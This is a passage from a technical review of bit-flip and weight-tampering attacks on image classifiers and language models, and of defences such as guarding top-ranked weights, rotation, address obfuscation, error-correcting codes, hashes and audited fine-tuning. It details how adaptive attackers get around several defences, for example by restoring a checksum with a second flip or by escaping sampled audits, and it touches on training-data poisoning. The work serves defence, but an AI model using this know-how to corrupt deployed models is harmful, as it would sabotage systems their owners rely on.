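The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, and L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. For one image in a ResNet-18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the weights had to move by at least 0.0032 to change the prediction. As Evans and Tanner pruned more of the network, the prediction changed only after the weights had moved by between 0.073 and 0.091, more than twenty times that minimum. They had trained this network to misbehave when pruned, so an ordinary network might tolerate larger changes. The minimum is approximate because they estimated L only at the current weights.

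A limit this low gives little protection against sign reversals. Reversing the sign of any weight larger than 0.0016 in magnitude changes it by more than 0.0032, yet nearly all such reversals are harmless. An attacker can use the theory to rule out changes that are too small to matter, but still needs a score to find which larger changes matter.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims an importance score works should include four controls:

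- **Random weights from the same layers.** Without them, a fragile layer can make a poor score look good. Chen and colleagues drew their random weights from the whole network, and the OBLIVION experiments had no random control. The number of draws matters too. If none of 20 random draws breaks a network, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, while 300 harmless draws would bring that figure down to 1%.
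- **Changes of equal size.** Reversing a weight of 2 moves it by 4, but reversing a random weight of 0.02 moves it by only 0.04. With equal curvature, the quadratic estimate predicts 10,000 times as much damage from the first. A fairer test of importance would move random weights in the same layer by 4 as well.
- **Several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in an experiment, such as a network's starting weights. Laurent and colleagues ran every experiment with five seeds and reported the spread. Datta and colleagues used one seed for their main masking experiments.
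- **Several measures of damage.** Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy can disagree widely, as they did when researchers removed super weights. Immediate and lasting damage can differ too. Laurent and colleagues compared the rise in loss after pruning with the error that remained after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.67 in their digit network but only 0.27 and 0.20 in two larger networks. If a network's owner is likely to retrain it, a study should measure the damage both before and after retraining.

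## Does protecting the important weights stop the attack?

Protecting the most important weights stops small attacks on some networks, but in others the attacker can do nearly as much damage by changing the unprotected weights. Other defences spread importance over many weights, hide the critical ones, or check the weights before using them. Most of these are weaker against an attacker who knows about them, and several protect only the model file or only the copy in memory.

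### Guarding the top of the ranking

A defender can compute the same importance scores as an attacker and protect the weights that rank highest. Galil and colleagues suggest storing several copies of each important sign bit and taking a majority vote whenever the network runs. An error-correcting code needs less storage, adding spare bits that let a computer find and undo a flip. Either method would take a lot of storage if it covered every weight, but little if it covered only a few. Two spare copies of 250,000 sign bits, 1% of those in ResNet-50, add about 62 kilobytes to a network of about 100 megabytes.

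To test the idea, they guarded the weights that Deep Neural Lesion ranks highest and then ran the Bit-Flip Attack, which chooses its own targets using real images. The table gives the relative accuracy reduction with up to ten flips:

| Network | No protection | Top 0.001% guarded | Top 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
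| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

With 1% of weights protected, three of the four networks kept nearly all their accuracy, but MobileNetV2 still lost almost half of its accuracy. Galil and colleagues nonetheless say that this level of protection nullifies the attack on every model.

They also tested protection on the 16 image classifiers that lose at least half their accuracy after 100,000 random sign reversals. Protecting a small share of the weights, chosen by size and starting from the largest 1%, greatly reduced the damage, while protecting a random 20% barely helped. Protecting a random 20% blocks about 20,000 of the reversals and protecting the largest 1% blocks only about 1,000, so most of the damage must come from the small number of reversals that hit large weights.

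Protecting only the sign bits leaves the exponent bits exposed. This is a serious gap in language models, because flipping a single exponent bit can be enough to ruin the model.

### Moving down the ranking

An attacker who knows which weights are guarded can skip them and target the next most important ones. Guarding only the top 30 weights in MobileNetV2 would not force the attacker to use more flips, because ten flips did the same damage with or without that protection. Language models can also have many alternative targets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the single-bit attack SBFA found 18 critical flips outside the model's most vulnerable weight matrix.

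Galil and colleagues stopped at ten flips for the sturdier networks, so their results do not show how many more an attacker would need. They also don't specify whether the attack's search avoided the guarded weights or wasted flips on them. If it wasted flips, an attacker who knew which weights were guarded would do better than the table suggests.

How well protection works depends on how quickly importance falls with rank. Suppose the damage from each change adds up and the defender guards the top 100 weights. If importance is proportional to 1/rank, an attacker needs about 1,800 changes to match the damage from changing the original top ten. If it is proportional to 1/√rank, the attacker needs only 57. A defender could estimate this from the network's own scores before deciding how many weights to guard, although interactions between weights would make the estimate rough.

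Galil and colleagues also report that sign reversals get past three older defences:

- **Weight scaling** stores each weight multiplied by a constant c and divides by c when the network runs, which shrinks any error added to the stored value. A sign reversal turns cθ into −cθ, and dividing by c gives −θ, so the scaling has no effect.
- **DeepNcode** stores each weight as a longer codeword and corrects small errors by choosing the nearest valid one. An attacker who can see the decoded values can look for a nearby codeword that decodes to a weight of the opposite sign, and flip enough bits to reach it.
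- **Binarisation** limits each weight to two values, so no flip can produce a huge number. A binary ResNet-18 still lost 60.7% of its accuracy after three sign reversals and 96.5% after ten.

### Spreading importance over many weights

If a network had no critical weights, defenders would not need to identify which weights to guard. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, try to bring language models closer to that state. They start with an experiment on random faults, in which they flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them, and reached 6,442 in the worst.

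Liu and Chen replayed the flips from representative collapses separately and found that some flips ruined the model on their own. The weights they traced all multiplied the same input, which reached a value of about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. A flip in one of these weights therefore did roughly 30 times as much harm as the same flip in a weight that multiplied a neighbouring input.

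They verified one such flip in each of three models. In Llama-2-7B, flipping the top bit of one weight raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. All three flipped weights had inputs in the top 0.3% of their layer by peak size. Three hand-checked cases are too few to show how common this pattern is, but the pattern matches the super weights, which also multiply very large inputs.

The defence rotates the inputs X and the weights W together:

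Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Q is orthogonal, so QQᵀ is the identity and the output Y does not change before rounding to 8 bits. The basic step replaces two inputs a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Repeating it d times spreads one large input over 2ᵈ positions and divides its size in each by 2^(d/2). For example, an input of 64 spread over 4,096 positions contributes 1 to each. Liu and Chen mix the largest inputs most thoroughly and the others less, to save computation.

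Rotation prevents any single weight change of a fixed size from causing a very large error in the layer's output. It does not reduce the average squared error from changing a randomly chosen weight by that amount, because it preserves the sum of the squared inputs. If one input is 64 and the other 4,095 are close to zero, such a change usually has little effect but occasionally causes a very large error. After rotation, changing any of the weights by the same amount causes the same small error.

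This defense worked well against random flips. None of the four protected models collapsed in 1,000 trials each, whereas Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4% of trials without protection. Zero collapses in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. QuaRot, an ordinary rotation designed for compressing models, also prevented every collapse, so the extra attention to large inputs made no visible difference in this test.

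It helped more against targeted flips. Liu and Chen reran the Bit-Flip Attack's search on each protected model and counted the flips that pushed perplexity above 100:

| Model | Ordinary rotation (QuaRot) | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five larger models | more than 100 | more than 100 |

Without protection, all eight models crossed the threshold after 2 to 18 flips. After 100 flips, the protected Qwen2.5-7B scored about as well as before on three multiple-choice tests. The defence added less than 0.6% to storage. Processing a prompt took 5 to 14% longer, and generating each token took 0.5 to 10% longer.

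Liu and Chen then gave the attacker full knowledge of the rotation and asked how many bits the attacker would have to flip to recreate the three known one-bit faults. The three faults required 1,906, 6,133 and 12,197 flips. By comparison, two flips were enough against RADAR, which checks groups of weights with short checksums, and one to six were enough against FaR, which rewires vulnerable connections.

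These large numbers are for reproducing one particular fault, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, and other attacks may need fewer flips. Rebuilding the fault exactly means changing thousands of weights slightly. In the example with an input of 64, an attacker could instead change 64 weights by the original amount, choosing directions so that their effects add up, and shift the output just as far. The Bit-Flip Attack might miss such a combination because it chooses one flip at a time and each flip looks harmless alone. Even so, it pushed OPT-125M's perplexity above 100 with only 79 flips. Rebuilding the fault took 1,906 flips but did more damage.

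The protection also covers only the main weight matrices. It leaves out the normalisation weights, the word embeddings, the stored description of the rotation, and the scale factors that convert 8-bit numbers back into weights. Altering one scale factor changes a whole group of weights.

### Moving the critical weights

An attacker who relies on hardware faults has to know where each target is stored in memory. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) exploits this by inserting dummy layers and neurons into the network when it loads. A dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix, and a dummy neuron has weights of zero, so neither changes the output. Both shift the weights stored after them to new addresses. The program then checks whether any address that used to hold a vulnerable weight now holds one again, and tries a new arrangement if so.

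With the important weights protected, the attack's bit flips hit more or less random weights. Ten flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 0.1%, but left the protected network at 75.9%. The success rate of T-BFA, which makes a network assign a whole class of images to the wrong class, fell from nearly 100% to between 0.1% and 21.4% across five networks. The defence made ResNet-20 run 6.6% slower.

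Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the random arrangement and flips all the bits within 3 to 11 addresses of each original target. In three of the five networks, this lowered accuracy by at most about four points more than the original attack did. Accuracy fell further in the other two, at worst from 85.4% to 76.1% in ResNet-20 and from 84.4% to about 75% in ResNet-32.

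The test is not very demanding, because a dummy layer moves the later weights much further than 11 addresses. A dummy layer with 16 channels, the narrowest width in ResNet-20, adds 256 weights, and one with 64 channels adds 4,096. An attacker searching so close to the old address would nearly always miss.

The test assumes that the attacker cannot read the altered model. Moving a weight does not make it less important, so an attacker with read access could score the weights again or find them by their known values. Yan and colleagues suggest rearranging the weights about every ten minutes, which helps if the attacker needs longer than that to read the weights and flip the bits. The dummy layers also add some important weights, because each 1 in the identity matrix carries a whole channel, but Yan and colleagues say that no attack in their tests hit the inserted weights.

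### Correcting errors when the model loads

Duan and colleagues' defence, ParDef, reorders and rescales the network's channels using a secret key, stores the 8-bit weights with an error-correcting code, and averages several runs with slight random noise in the weights. If the top two classes are close, it makes 25 noisy runs and takes a vote.

The program decodes the weights once, when it loads the model. In an attack with 50 flips, it repaired 64 to 70% of the damaged blocks of weights. It detected but could not repair another 29 to 36%, and decoded at most 0.6% to wrong values without detecting an error. An uncorrectable block is supposed to stop the model from loading, so most 50-flip attacks would have prevented loading, and the success rates below presumably come from models that ran anyway. This safeguard prevents wrong answers, but it also gives an attacker who only wants to disable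 the system an easy way to do so.

Duan and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to individual parts of the defence, and then attackers who combined these methods. A success is an image that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The ranges cover two image networks on three datasets:

| Attack | Unprotected | ParDef, separate adaptations | ParDef, combined adaptations |
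|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 50 flips | 71–85% | 34–41% | 42–50% |
| Structured, whole channels | 80–93% | 40–61% | 49–70% |
| Continuous, small changes to many weights | 20–59% | 5–19% | 10–24% |

The defence helps in every case, but the strongest attacks still succeed on about half the images or more when they target individual bits or whole channels. When the combined attack made continuous changes to VGG16 on CIFAR-100, protection lowered its success rate only from 25.7% to 24.4% of images.

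On one network, removing the secret-key step, which reorders channels and rescales weights, raised the success of a structured attack from 18.4% to 67.6%. This is surprising because the key should matter little to an attacker who can score the deployed weights directly. Reordering channels moves the important weights without making them less important, and rescaling leaves the product of weight and gradient unchanged. The attack may have relied on the original order of the channels, or the rescaling may have changed how weights round to 8 bits. The protection also depends on keeping the key in trusted hardware, a part of the processor that other software cannot read.

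ParDef reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points in these networks. Typical running time rose by no more than about 7%, but if every image triggered the 25 runs, the network would take three and a half to four times as long.

Duan and colleagues also compared changes to the model file with changes made in memory after loading. ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91% before the attack. It fell to 50.2% with 75 flips in the file and to 27.4% with 75 flips in memory. The flips in memory lowered accuracy more because the program had already finished its error correction.

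### Checking weights with hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit changes the fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. A hash therefore detects a change to any weight equally well, however carefully the attacker chose it. Short checksums don't provide the same guarantee. Liu and Chen defeated RADAR with two bit flips, using one to do the damage and the other to restore the checksum.

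A hash check needs a trusted fingerprint of the correct weights and detects only changes made before the check. Protecting a running model therefore requires repeated checks, which slow it down. In Liu and Chen's tests, RADAR's repeated checks added 2 to 5% to the time to process a prompt, but more than doubled the time to generate each token in the two largest models.

Hashes can also help audit training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. During training, the company sends the client hashes of the weights and intermediate results for each block. A block is a few layers over a few training steps. The client later picks blocks at random, and trusted hardware repeats the calculations for those blocks and compares the results. For Qwen3-14B, keeping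 these records made training 11 to 28% slower.

If the client checks a share π of the blocks and the company has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If an attack alters 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random catches the tampering about 65% of the time. An attack on one important weight may alter only one block, and the same check would catch it 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch the attacks that benefit most from importance scores.

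Even checking the right block might not be enough. Jin and colleagues allow small differences between the recorded and repeated results because different processors round numbers differently. Suppose a layer has 10 million weights, and someone reverses the sign of one that is ten times the typical size. The relative difference in the layer's weights is 20/√10,000,000, or about 0.6%, so the altered layer would pass if the tolerance were looser than that.

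### Before loading or in memory

The defences act at different points:

| Defence | Main effect | Change to the file before loading | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies or codes for top weights | repairs the change | covered if the attacker does not alter the copies or code too | covered if the program checks them at each use |
| Rotated Robustness | limits the effect | covered for a small number of changes | covered for a small number of changes |
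| ObfusBFA | makes flips miss their targets | not covered | covered if the attacker cannot read the new arrangement |
| ParDef | repairs or detects the change, and limits what remains | covered in part | only the averaging of noisy runs helps |
| Hash of the finished weights | detects the change | covered | covered only if the program repeats the check |

None of these software measures prevents faults in the memory chip. ObfusBFA comes closest, because it keeps the attacker from hitting the chosen weight. An attacker who can rewrite the whole model file can make far more changes than rotation is designed to withstand, so the file needs a hash check even if the network tolerates a few flips.

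### Restoring a clean copy

If an attacker altered a finished network, replacing its weights with a verified clean copy removes the damage completely, without retraining. NeuroPots, an earlier defence that Yan and colleagues describe, keeps such a copy in trusted hardware. It plants decoy weights that attract bit flips, uses checksums to detect the flips, and then restores the affected weights. But the same weights are still critical after restoration, so an attacker who still has access can repeat the attack.

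Restoring the final weights does not help if the damage arose during training, because the saved copy contains the damage too and would still pass a hash check. The owner has to return to a checkpoint from before the damage and repeat the later training without the harmful data or updates. For example, if the poisoning began with the second task, a checkpoint saved after the first restores the first task's accuracy but loses everything the network learned afterwards. In federated learning, an attacker who takes part from the first round leaves no useful clean checkpoint, so the server has to rely on limiting each participant's influence during training.

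An audit like AFTUNE can show that the company followed the agreed procedure, and its records can help find where a deviation began. But the client supplies the training data, and if that data is already poisoned, an honest company will train on it as agreed and the damaged model will pass the audit.
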